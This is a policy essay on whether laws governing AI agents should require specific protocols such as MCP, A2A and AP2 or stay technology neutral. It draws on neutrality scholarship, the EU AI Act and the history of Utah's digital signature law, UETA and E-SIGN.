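# Should laws on AI agents name specific technical protocols or stay technology neutral?

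## AI agents and the protocols they use

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or editing files, for a person or an organisation. An agent can book a flight, while a chatbot can only recommend one. Agents act through tools, the industry's name for functions that an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a calendar or a shop's order system. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. It separates tools that only read or analyse data from those that change something, for example by sending an email or moving money. The second group rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use over that period.

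Agents connect to tools and to each other through agent protocols, which are published sets of rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools, users or other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which covers messages between agents, in April 2025. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond explain in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) that without a shared format, each pair of agent and tool might need its own way of connecting.

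Some lawmakers want agents to be identifiable, act only with permission, leave a record of their actions and stop when their users tell them to. A law can state those goals and let developers choose how to meet them, or it can require a particular protocol. It is hard to judge between these approaches without knowing roughly what the protocols do, and an ordinary purchase illustrates most of their functions.

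### One purchase from start to finish

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant whose agent has to order an ingredient at short notice. Suppose the ingredient is saffron, and the owner has told the agent to keep the kitchen stocked and spend no more than $200 on any order.

The owner first has to give the agent access to the restaurant's stock system. MCP handles this with OAuth, an older web standard that lets one program use an account on another. The owner signs in to the stock system in a browser and approves the agent's access. The system then issues a token, a string of data that the agent sends with each request. A token can limit access, so this one might let the agent read stock levels and do nothing else.

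The stock system sits behind an MCP server, a small program that offers tools to agents. The agent requests a list of the server's tools and calls the one that reports stock by name. The restaurant has no saffron, so the agent turns to the usual wholesaler, which in this example also runs an MCP server, with a tool for searching its catalogue. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives an example of such a call, in which a program named "my-app" uses a tool named "search" to look for "otters". Each request also includes the date of the protocol version the caller is using. If the server needs something from a person partway through, such as a confirmation, it replies that input is required, and the agent's software sends the call again with the answer attached.

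The wholesaler has no saffron either, so the agent uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent to find some. It learns about that agent from its Agent Card, a published description of what the agent can do, which protocol versions it supports and what security it requires. The supplier's agent opens a task, which has its own identifier, and quotes a price and a delivery time. It may take several turns, suggest a substitute, or pause until the restaurant's agent sends more information or authorisation. The restaurant's agent can follow the task's progress but cannot see how the supplier's agent does the work.

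Payment involves two more protocols. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) sets the format of the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries proof that the buyer authorised the payment. The $200 limit matters most at this step, because the token for the stock system does not affect it. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) also lists recent payment protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe.

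Once the saffron ships, the record of the order is split among the businesses involved. The supplier has the A2A task and the proof of payment, the wholesaler may have a log of the unsuccessful search, and the restaurant has whatever its agent software saved.

### Identity, authority, records and revocation

Four aspects of this purchase matter to lawmakers: who the agent is and whom it acts for (identity), what it may do (authority), what it did (records), and how its user withdraws permission (revocation).

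Officials in the United States use much the same list. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes studying how organisations can identify agents, authorise them, tie them to the people they act for, and log their actions. Revocation has no separate heading in the draft, but it comes up in a question about managing an agent's cryptographic keys and in the description of a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across systems.

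The draft by Booth and colleagues names six candidate protocols and standards. They include MCP, and OAuth because MCP depends on it. The other four cover login, software identification, account management and access rules. Booth and colleagues describe none of the six as a way of keeping records, although they ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. A law that named only MCP would therefore cover part of the authority function, and would depend on OAuth even for that part.

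The sample call also leaves the customer's identity unclear. "My-app, version 1.0" is the name of a program, so the wholesaler cannot tell from it which restaurant is asking or who owns it. That link has to come from the token, and in the saffron case the owner may be asleep when the agent needs a new one. According to the roadmap that the Model Context Protocol maintainers published in November 2026, MCP authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for a user who is not there. The roadmap says existing servers work around this with access keys that people paste in by hand and with long-lived tokens. Both make access harder to revoke, because a pasted key works for anyone who holds a copy and a long-lived token keeps working until somebody cancels it. The maintainers plan to give agents identities of their own and are coordinating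 that work with groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

One limit of the NIST project bears on any law about shopping agents. Booth and colleagues confine the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it touches. They leave out agents that arrive from untrusted sources, which is the position of a shop when a stranger's agent turns up to buy something. The project is still at an early stage: NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre in charge, invites comments on a rolling basis. (The page has "SI", for "super intelligence", where the draft had "AI".)

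### Protocols, standards, versions and implementations

Engineers use "protocol" and "standard" loosely, but a law must use them precisely. A protocol is a set of rules. It becomes a standard when a recognised body approves it, or when so many developers adopt it that it becomes the common reference. Bucknall and colleagues note that the boundary blurs in practice. OpenAI, Google and Amazon back MCP, for example, although no government told them to.

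A protocol version is one edition of the protocol's text. MCP names its versions by date, so MCP 2025-11-25 and MCP 2026-07-28 are two versions of the same protocol. The later one drops the exchange of messages that began a connection in earlier versions. The maintainers aim to publish the next version on 30 March 2027. A2A numbers its versions instead, and reached 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026.

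An implementation is software that puts a version into practice. Most developers build theirs on a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library in their programming language, rather than write one from scratch. The MCP project runs conformance tests on its official SDKs, which are repeatable checks of whether the software follows the protocol's text. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the Ruby SDK passed all of these tests for two versions, so one SDK can support several versions. An SDK can also contain bugs unrelated to the protocol's text, and third parties who write their own implementations are free to depart from the text altogether. A statutory duty to "use MCP" would therefore leave unclear which version a developer must use and whether software that departs from it on a small point complies.

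Four organisations come up repeatedly in this field:

- NIST is a US federal agency that publishes technical guidelines; under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* it convenes industry to develop standards and open protocols for agents.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open community of engineers that looks after most of the internet's core protocols, and governments have no formal role in it.
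- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops formal international standards through national standards bodies, including standards on AI.
- The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026.

### How many people use MCP and A2A

The MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly SDK downloads in July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day as that count, gives a figure of more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Stein found more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026.

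Download counts are a rough measure of use. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, and Stein, who used download counts to estimate which tools agents use, could not observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. The counts also provide little information about shopping, since tools for software development and other computing work made up 67% of Stein's collection and 90% of the downloads. Financial transactions were a small category, but Stein identifies them as an area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast, and tracked them in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

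Published figures for A2A count the organisations that back it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), from April, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), from August, both give a total of more than 150. An organisation can back a protocol without running much on it, so named deployments are better evidence of use. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside apps. Tencent is using A2A to connect WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can start a message or a call by asking the assistant. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support A2A on their cloud platforms.

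Both sets of numbers come from organisations with an interest in the protocols. Still, MCP would be an obvious candidate for a lawmaker who wanted to name a protocol for connecting agents to tools. For messages between agents, A2A has had little competition since IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025, but there is much less evidence of how heavily anyone uses it.

### Statutes, regulations and guidance

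A law can name a protocol at three levels, and the level decides how much the name matters.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that usually only the legislature can change. If a statute requires MCP, the requirement stands until the legislature votes to change it. A regulation is a legally binding rule that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by a statute. The agency can replace one protocol with another without going back to the legislature, provided that it follows the required procedure, which often includes public consultation. In the European Union, however, a regulation such as the AI Act is legislation that the Parliament and the Council adopt, so it corresponds to a statute, and the European Commission makes more detailed rules under it.

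Guidance is a public body's advice on how to comply with the law or on what good practice looks like. Ignoring it does not in itself break the law, although a court or an inspector may take it into account. The draft by Booth and colleagues has even less authority because it is only a request for comments. It also includes a disclaimer that mentioning a commercial product does not amount to recommending it. MCP's inclusion in the draft's list would have legal effect only if a statute or regulation gave it one.

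### Two clauses for the same duty

Suppose that a legislature wants to make sure that an agent has its user's permission. It could write the duty in general terms:

> A person who operates an AI agent must ensure that the agent acts only under a verifiable and revocable grant of authority from its user.

Or it could name a protocol and its version:

> A person who operates an AI agent must obtain the user's authority by the authorisation procedure in the Model Context Protocol, version 2026-07-28.

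Under the first clause, the OAuth token for the restaurant's stock system would probably qualify, and the AP2 proof of payment or a method not yet invented might too. The operator has to judge whether a grant is "verifiable", and a regulator or a court may later disagree. Under the second clause, the operator has a published text to build to and test against. But the clause covers only the steps that ran over MCP, which in the saffron order were the stock check and the wholesaler's search. The supplier's agent and the payment used other protocols. The clause also does not mention revocation, so the user can revoke access only as far as the MCP procedure allows. An operator who moved to the version planned for March 2027 would be in breach, even if the newer procedure were safer.

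Whether a legislature should enact the first clause, the second, or something in between depends largely on how long a protocol version stays safe and current, and on whether anyone can enforce the open duty in the first clause.

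## What technology neutrality means, and how closely a law can name a technology

Lawyers call a clause technology neutral when it requires, for example, a "verifiable and revocable grant of authority" but leaves the method open. The idea has had wide support since the 1990s, but Reed (2007) found in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that its supporters use the phrase "in a number of divergent senses". Four senses matter for agent protocols, and a law can be neutral in one but not in another.

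### Four senses of "technology neutral"

In the narrowest sense, a neutral law does not favour one technology over its rivals. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, describe this as a warning to regulators not to pick winners in a fast-moving market. A law that requires operators to use MCP is not neutral in this sense, because an operator who uses another protocol instead breaks the law.

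People also use the phrase to mean that equivalent conduct should face the same rules, online or offline, whatever equipment is involved. Maxwell and Bourreau give the example of Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices in any medium. Under this meaning, an AI agent ordering saffron for the restaurant would owe the same duties as an employee ordering it by phone.

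In another sense of the term, a rule is neutral if it sets the effect the lawmaker wants and leaves the means open. For example, a radio rule might cap the interference a transmitter causes without requiring a particular transmission technology.

In the last sense, a neutral law is one that lawmakers drafted to outlast today's technology. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", a phrase that has since covered formats that did not exist in 1976. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this sense as the most useful one for legislators, but only up to a point. The less a law refers to specific technologies, the longer it lasts, but the less certain people can be about what it requires. Koops would settle the balance case by case, based on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently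 people need certainty.

The open clause on authority passes some of these tests because it favours no protocol, describes an effect and could last for decades. It fails another because it applies only to "a person who operates an AI agent", and so treats software differently from the employee with the phone. Much of the disagreement over neutrality arises because some people are comparing one protocol with another while others are comparing AI with everything else.

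### Legal rules that prefer neutral drafting

Several legal instruments already lean towards neutral or performance-based rules. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* tells member states to write technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". The Jean Monnet Program (2025) explains that these regulations set out product characteristics such as size, functions or labelling. Because the agreement deals with trade in goods, the article would apply more directly to a phone or fridge sold with an agent inside it than to an agent that runs as an online service.

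In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 tells federal agencies to use, where practical, standards that private bodies develop by consensus instead of writing their own. It also asks them to prefer performance standards, which state the required results and how to verify them, but not how to achieve them. An agency that follows the circular may therefore name an outside technical document while choosing one that leaves engineers some freedom in how they meet it.

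The European Union's telecoms framework of 2002, Directive 2002/21/EC, made neutrality a guiding principle for national regulators. Its recitals define a neutral rule as one that neither imposes a particular type of technology nor discriminates in its favour. Before then, as Maxwell and Bourreau recount, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules. The new framework applied the same competition test to all of them, but the results still differed, since regulators could make the owners of copper networks share their lines without requiring the same of other networks. In 2009 the EU extended the principle to radio spectrum, so a mobile operator with an old licence for GSM, the second-generation phone standard, could ask to use that spectrum for 4G.

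These instruments all leave room for exceptions, and none forbids a legislature to name a protocol. A government might want an exception when it needs a single standard. Europe imposed GSM in the 1990s, for example, because policymakers thought one standard was critical for a European market in handsets that worked across borders. Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether voluntary standards would have done better, but they say the risk of a regulator's error rises with the speed of change. That counts against naming a protocol as new as MCP.

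### The case for neutral law

Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, opposes neutrality as a general principle but begins with the best arguments for it, which are consistency, keeping up with change, and the limits of what legislators know. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 illustrates all three. It treated calls carried by satellite differently from calls carried by cable. As traffic moved to fibre-optic cable, officials complained that they faced heavy procedures to listen to foreigners abroad, when the same calls by satellite would have required almost none. Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets in 2007 and 2008.

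Think tanks that favour light regulation have recently applied the same reasoning to AI. In *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute complains that Colorado's definition of an AI system is so loose that it is hard to exclude a light switch. It wants the law to punish bad outcomes however they come about, which leads to the conclusion that there should be no AI-specific regulation. Lyons (2025), in *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership*, makes a narrower case against rules on how developers build models. He argues that such rules raise the cost of entry and make products more alike, so the law should focus on outputs, such as a discriminatory hiring decision.

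The Cato Institute cites a 2024 notice in which FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, reminded firms that their existing duties applied to AI and added no new ones. Cato concedes that general laws have risks too, because an agency can stretch an old rule until it blocks a useful product. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that when legislators write rules for one technology, its largest companies have the strongest incentive to shape them.

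Most of this concerns treating AI the same as everything else. Applied strictly, it counts against both clauses on authority, the open one and the one that names MCP, because both single out AI agents. That makes it less useful to a legislature that has already decided to regulate agents. The exception is a proposal by ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, in comments to the White House science office. US vehicle rules assume a human driver and even require a foot-operated brake. ICLE would replace such rules with a requirement that the vehicle can keep its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. A lawmaker could treat agents the same way, by listing what they must be able to do.

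ICLE also argues for waiting, since a regulator who acts early gives up the chance to learn from what goes wrong. Its main precedent is a 2004 law that postponed safety rules for commercial human spaceflight while companies gained experience. That law covered one industry with few customers, all of whom signed a form about the risks, whereas a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has signed no such form.

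### What the critics say

Ohm answers each argument for neutrality. He responds to the demand for consistency by arguing that legislators should treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently, and that they can tell which are similar only by studying them. In the surveillance example, other experts told Congress that telephone companies had also carried many overseas calls by cable in 1978, so the old distinction may have been deliberate. Ohm does not settle who was right, but he suspects that Congress never looked hard at the question because it had already accepted neutrality as a principle.

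He objects that neutral laws keep up with change by expanding into areas that legislators never considered. A 1994 US statute required telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy to wiretap, and the hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet calling, over the objections of libraries and universities.

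The third reply, from Ohm, is that a neutral surveillance law gives the executive power over future decisions, and the executive wants to do the surveillance. This argument is much weaker for AI agents, because the duties would fall on private companies and a regulator would have less to gain from stretching them. The worry about unplanned expansion applies more easily to agents. Legislators thinking only of shopping agents might write a logging duty that later covers software on a hospital ward.

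In copyright law, Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) makes a wider attack, which Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out under Greenberg's four headings:

- Prediction: legislators cannot foresee what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology.
- Penumbra: a broad rule has a wide zone of doubtful cases, and people litigate there for years because Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating.
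- Perspective: the outcome depends on how a judge frames the comparison. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let users download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for holding them liable.
- Pretense: a rule that extends old rights to new technology can protect established businesses against newcomers.

Greenberg proposes listing categories of technology, having an agency place new inventions in them, and charging a set licence fee for whatever does not fit. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's analysis of the problem but doubts this solution, because each category would have unclear boundaries and courts would have more of them to argue about. A statute that listed types of agent protocol would have the same problem. MCP and A2A are easy to tell apart today, but a protocol that merged their functions would not fit neatly into either category.

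Neutral drafting can also favour the protocol that is already dominant. If a law on agents leaves the method open and most developers already build on MCP, most will comply through MCP, and its maintainers will in effect decide how people grant authority to agents. Legislators will have made a political choice without debating it. Naming MCP would entrench it further, but an open clause does not by itself create competition between protocols.

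### Ojanen's study of the EU AI Act

The fullest recent test of these claims is Ojanen (2025), *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*. Ojanen asked whether neutrality makes the EU's AI Act more durable, and compared how different parties used the idea of neutrality or future-proofing in nine documents: the final Act, the European Commission's 2021 draft, its published answers to common questions, a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, a European Parliament explainer, a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, two industry statements, and one from civil society groups. Ojanen also judged the Act on its definition of AI, its approach to risk, and its enforcement.

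Neutrality helped the Act define AI broadly enough to cover systems that nobody has built yet. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that a neutral law would cover only machine-learning systems that people cannot interpret. Ojanen points out that such a law would discriminate between kinds of AI, so it would not be neutral.

The broad definition was not enough, because the 2021 draft regulated AI by its intended use, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022, have no single intended use. The final Act therefore added duties for general-purpose models regardless of their use, with heavier duties for models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications "and not the technology as such". Ojanen agrees that the added duties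 depart from neutrality, but argues that without them the Act would have been badly out of date from the start.

Results on the other two factors were mixed. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to European standards bodies, where industry has strong influence. That keeps the Act flexible, but it moves decisions about safety and rights away from elected politicians. The duty to manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks also does little about unexpected ones. The Commission can amend parts of the Act, including the training threshold, without a new law, which helps enforcement. Ojanen thinks this power makes the Act more durable but weakens democratic control.

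The study is persuasive about what neutrality means, but it is weaker evidence about durability. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and Ojanen acknowledges that its durability is still only potential. "More future-proof" here means that the Act covers more systems. The Act also departs only mildly from neutrality, since it picks out a class of models by a numerical threshold that the Commission can change and names no model or company. The study therefore supports writing a special rule for AI agents as a class, but gives little support to writing MCP into a statute.

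Ojanen also observes that neutrality works mostly at the top of a legal system, because someone further down has to be specific before anyone can comply. The AI Act's general duties become technical standards, and the open clause on authority would eventually become a particular login procedure in particular software. Legislators who don't name a method leave the choice to an agency, a standards body, a court or the developers.

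### A ladder of specificity

A law can state only a goal, name a dated version of a protocol, or take one of several positions in between. The table shows one duty, that an operator log what its agent does, written at six levels of specificity. To "sign" a message here means to attach a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the message.

| Step | The duty | What the operator can still choose |
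|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A user must be able to find out afterwards what an agent did on the user's behalf. | Whether to keep a log or rely on other evidence, such as receipts |
| Function | An operator must keep a record of every action its agent takes for a user. | Any form of record |
| Required property | An operator must keep that record in a form that reveals any later change. | Any method that exposes changes |
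| Listed option | An operator complies if it signs and stores its agent's messages in a format on the regulator's list, which includes MCP. Other methods that reveal changes stay lawful. | Any method, but an unlisted one needs proof that it works |
| Named protocol | An operator must connect its agent to tools through MCP, and sign and store every message. | Protocol version, software and storage |
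| Named version | An operator must connect its agent to tools through MCP version 2026-07-28, and sign and store every message. | Software and storage |

Lower rows of the table specify more exactly what the operator must build, but they cover less of what the agent does. A law that names only the function requires the restaurant's log to include the whole saffron order, while one that names MCP requires only the steps that ran over MCP.

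As a rule of thumb, Ohm suggests that a law describe a technology one or two steps above the most specific level. In 2000 the press discovered that the FBI was using an internet monitoring tool called Carnivore. Congress first required reports on surveillance devices on a "packet-switched data network", wording that Ohm thinks is about right. It later passed another reporting duty that referred to the tool by its new name, DCS-1000, and "any subsequent version", which Ohm calls a mistake. The advice depends on how finely one divides the steps, but in this table it would rule out naming a version in a statute and make naming a protocol doubtful.

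Ohm sees one advantage in laws that name a specific technology. When people abandon the technology, the law lapses and the legislature has to think again. This is true of laws that apply *to* a named technology, such as a wiretap rule for telephones, but not of laws that require people *to use* one, because the operators they bind are not free to switch when something better appears. "An operator whose agent uses MCP must store its messages" would lapse once operators abandoned MCP, whereas "an operator must use MCP" would require them to keep using it.

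### Neutral, vague and performance-based

A law can be technology neutral without being vague, although Ohm defines neutral provisions partly by their "general, vague, open-textured terms". A provision is neutral if it doesn't prefer a particular means, and vague if people can't tell whether they have complied. "An agent must stop within 60 seconds of its user's instruction" favours no technology, and anyone can check compliance by timing it. "An operator must make appropriate use of MCP" names a protocol, but people can't tell what counts as appropriate use.

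Performance-based rules are neutral rules that state a result and a way to measure it. The 60-second rule is performance-based, while a general ban on fraud is neutral but sets no level of performance. Maxwell and Bourreau note that performance rules can be hard on small companies, which may not know what equipment would achieve the result, and that compliance can be expensive for regulators to verify. Some neutral laws help small companies by giving examples of technologies that would comply.

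A duty to keep tamper-evident logs, the "required property" in the table, is harder to classify. It names no product, but it rules out ordinary text files, which an operator can edit without trace, and agents that protect privacy by keeping no record. One way to comply is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. An operator could still rewrite the whole chain, unless it regularly gave the latest fingerprint to an outsider. Other ways to comply include sending copies of the log to an independent company or using storage that physically prevents overwriting. Because several unrelated methods would satisfy the duty, it is neutral between ways of securing a log, though not between keeping records and keeping none. If only one vendor could meet the duty, the law would favour that vendor as much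 as if it had named it.

Wording that mentions no technology can also impose specific choices. Maxwell and Bourreau describe how engineers who divide radio spectrum into channels have certain equipment in mind, so a licence open to any technology on paper suits some much better than others. For agents, the equivalent might be a rule that the user must approve every purchase on a screen. The rule favours no protocol, but it would stop the restaurant's agent from buying saffron while the owner slept, even within a limit the owner had set the day before.

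Conversely, a law can name many technologies and still be neutral in effect. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines a computer as an "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device". Congress meant the list to cover everything, and a federal appeals court has read it to include mobile phones and iPods. A statute that referred to "MCP, A2A or any other protocol" would work in the same way. The named protocols would serve as examples and exclude nobody, provided that the law gave no advantage for using them.

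## What electronic signature laws show about naming a technology

Laws on electronic signatures are the closest precedent for laws on agent protocols. In the 1990s businesses wanted to make contracts over the internet but could not reliably tell who had sent a message. Many experts expected one technology to solve the problem, and in 1995 Utah wrote it into a statute. Most other American legislatures adopted rules that treat all electronic methods alike. The European Union accepted every method but gave extra legal weight to one kind.

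### Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995

An electronic signature can be anything electronic that a person uses to sign, including a typed name at the end of an email. A digital signature is a kind of electronic signature that uses public-key cryptography. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can look up. To sign a contract, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the text, called a hash, and encrypts it with the private key. The recipient's software decrypts the hash with the public key and compares it with a hash of the text that arrived. If the two hashes match, the text has not changed, and it was signed by someone who had the private key.

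That person may be an impostor, since a forger could publish a key under the restaurant owner's name. To prevent this, certification authorities check a person's identity and issue a certificate that ties the person to a public key. They also publish lists of certificates they have revoked, for example because someone stole the private key. This system is called a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

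Utah was the first state to legislate for a public key infrastructure. According to *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996), a division of the state's commerce department licensed certification authorities under the Utah Digital Signature Act. A licensed authority had to post a financial guarantee, employ competent staff, use a "trustworthy system" and undergo a yearly audit. Only lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and some public bodies could hold a licence until the legislature dropped that restriction in 1996. The Act's stated purposes included giving legal effect to standards "such as X.509", a certificate format from the International Telecommunication Union.

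Documents signed through a licensed authority carried the same legal weight as notarised ones, and courts presumed that the owner of the key had used it. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation*, the owner could rebut this presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", whereas a person can challenge a signature on paper simply by denying it.

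Participation in Utah's licensing scheme was voluntary. Unlicensed certification authorities could operate in the state, and the drafters accepted in their commentary that a signature without a licensed certificate might be valid under other law. The Act was therefore closer to a listed option than to a required protocol.

State officials expected a busy market for certifying keys. George Danielson, who coordinated Utah's scheme, predicted in Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* that national banks would certify keys for the riskiest deals, while a corner shop would supply keys good for $250, enough to order from the Sears catalogue. Other states followed Utah, and Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, counted thirteen with general digital signature statutes, at least six of which also regulated certification authorities.

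### Why almost nobody used the Utah Act

The use that legislators had most wanted to encourage was contracts between strangers on the internet. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Winn (2001) reported that very few of these contracts, and possibly none, relied on certificates in early 2001. Since 1998, the certificate company VeriSign had supplied financial institutions with more than 25,000 certificates for servers, but only about 345 for the users who connected to them.

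Utah itself began to step back in 2000, when its legislature changed "shall" to "may" in the clause that made the state a certification authority (Utah Legislature, 2000). Phil Windley, Utah's chief information officer in 2002, wrote before the repeal that the law was "not being used", but in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* he still thought the state could rescue the idea by issuing a digital signature with every driving licence.

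Liability was one reason for the lack of interest. A key owner who carelessly let someone else get the private key faced unlimited losses, while a cardholder who was careless with a card number generally owed no more than $50. FindLaw quotes one commentator's summary: "Grandma chooses a poor password and loses her house." Biddle also objected that a certification authority could in effect cap its liability at the amount of its guarantee, even if its mistakes cost people more.

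Businesses also had easier ways to manage the risk. Online shops used the credit card checks that mail-order companies had developed, such as comparing billing addresses and screening for fraud. Regular trading partners agreed in advance how they would identify each other. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, thought sellers wrote off fraud as a cost of business because nobody wanted to slow online sales by adding a registration step for customers.

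The cryptography was sound, and web browsers were already using it in Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and helps confirm that the site is genuine. Winn attributes part of SSL's success to users not having to sign anything. Utah's drafters had picked a useful technology but misjudged what people would use it for. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with an agent protocol, for example by requiring shops to use one that turns out to be useful mainly inside companies.

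Winn found an exception in the American electricity industry, where companies used certificates to reserve capacity on transmission lines. Federal regulators had set up the system, and its members all followed the same procedures, so the certificates did not have to create trust between strangers. A rule requiring one protocol for agents that move money between banks would resemble this case more than Utah's.

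Utah repealed the Act in 2006. The National Notary Association says the state did so because PKI had not caught on there and because Utah's commitment to one technology conflicted with two technology-neutral statutes from around 2000, UETA and E-SIGN. The lack of use was probably decisive, because a voluntary scheme could have remained in law alongside a neutral statute. Senator Lyle Hillyard, who had sponsored the Utah Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), also sponsored the repeal. Minutes from the Utah Legislature (2006) show that a House committee approved it with no votes against.

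By then, references to digital signatures had spread to other statutes. The original version of the Utah Legislature's repeal bill, *S.B. 20*, removed 29 sections and amended 12 more, including provisions on notaries, limited liability companies and controlled substances. A legislature that wrote MCP into one statute could face the same clean-up if later laws copied the reference.

FindLaw's article also reports worries that such laws would tie commerce to a few patent holders, discourage alternatives such as fingerprint recognition, and impose a rigid hierarchy of authorities. The Utah Act could have done little of this, because so few people used it. It is good evidence that legislators can back a technology that the market then ignores, but we can learn little from it about lock-in, which happens only after people adopt a technology.

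### The neutral American statutes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999 as a model for states to adopt. Under UETA, a court cannot refuse to enforce a signature or contract merely because it is electronic. The law applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and it attributes a signature to a person only if that person's act produced it.

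UETA contains no presumption in favour of any technology, so a business enforcing an electronic contract must prove that the other party made it. Winn supports this approach because it gives businesses a reason to develop reliable systems of their own, as Visa and MasterCard did with their network rules. In Winn's view, a statute can leave out technical details and still make people responsible for weak security.

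States gradually moved towards this model. An article on *Washington's Electronic Signature Act* called that state's law an anachronism and urged legislators to adopt UETA. By 2021, 49 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted versions of it, with New York the exception (Troutman Pepper, 2021). That is strong evidence that legislators found the neutral wording workable, but weaker evidence that the wording made online trade grow, since Winn found trade growing rapidly in 2001 because of card payments and private agreements.

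In June 2000, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which applies the same basic rule to interstate and foreign commerce. A state can replace the federal rule by adopting UETA in its standard form or by writing its own procedures. But under the U.S. Code, those procedures must not "require, or accord greater legal status or effect to" a specific technology for creating, sending, storing or authenticating electronic records and signatures. The restriction does not cover a state's own purchasing.

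Lawyers disagree about how much this clause forbids. In an early discussion draft, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000*, Nimmer compares two imaginary state laws. One recognises electronic signatures only if they use "XYZ" technology. The other recognises all electronic signatures, but presumes that a signature made with XYZ comes from the person the technology identifies. Nimmer argues that E-SIGN displaces the first law but not the second, because the federal rule concerns whether an electronic signature is valid, not who made it.

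The broader reading is that any legal advantage for a named technology is unlawful. The words "greater legal status" give it some support, and Senator Spencer Abraham said they would stop a state from giving one technology a "leg-up". But Abraham added that states could still set up systems for certifying authorities, and Nimmer takes this as support for the narrower reading.

The clause could affect a state law on AI agents. E-SIGN also prevents a state from refusing to recognise a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. If a state enforced agents' purchases only when the user had granted authority through MCP, E-SIGN would probably displace that law, even on Nimmer's reading. A law that instead presumed that an agent using MCP had its user's authority would probably survive on Nimmer's reading and fail on the broader one. A duty to keep logs, with a fine for breach,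 would raise less difficulty because it would not decide whether a contract was valid.

Freedman (2001), in *The Electronic Signatures Act*, argues that E-SIGN "creates as many problems as it strives to solve" and contains inconsistent standards. The rules for government agencies are an example. Agencies that interpret the Act generally may not favour a specific technology, but the U.S. Code lets them set performance standards for the accuracy and integrity of stored records. Those standards may depart from neutrality if they serve an important governmental objective and are substantially related to it, though this does not let an agency require a particular type of software or hardware. Agencies may also require people to file records in specified formats.

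These exceptions make sense because an agency has to be able to read what it receives. But they make E-SIGN less neutral about how people store and file records than it is about how private parties sign, where it is neutral. A regulator that wanted AI agents' logs in a common format would have a similar reason for an exception.

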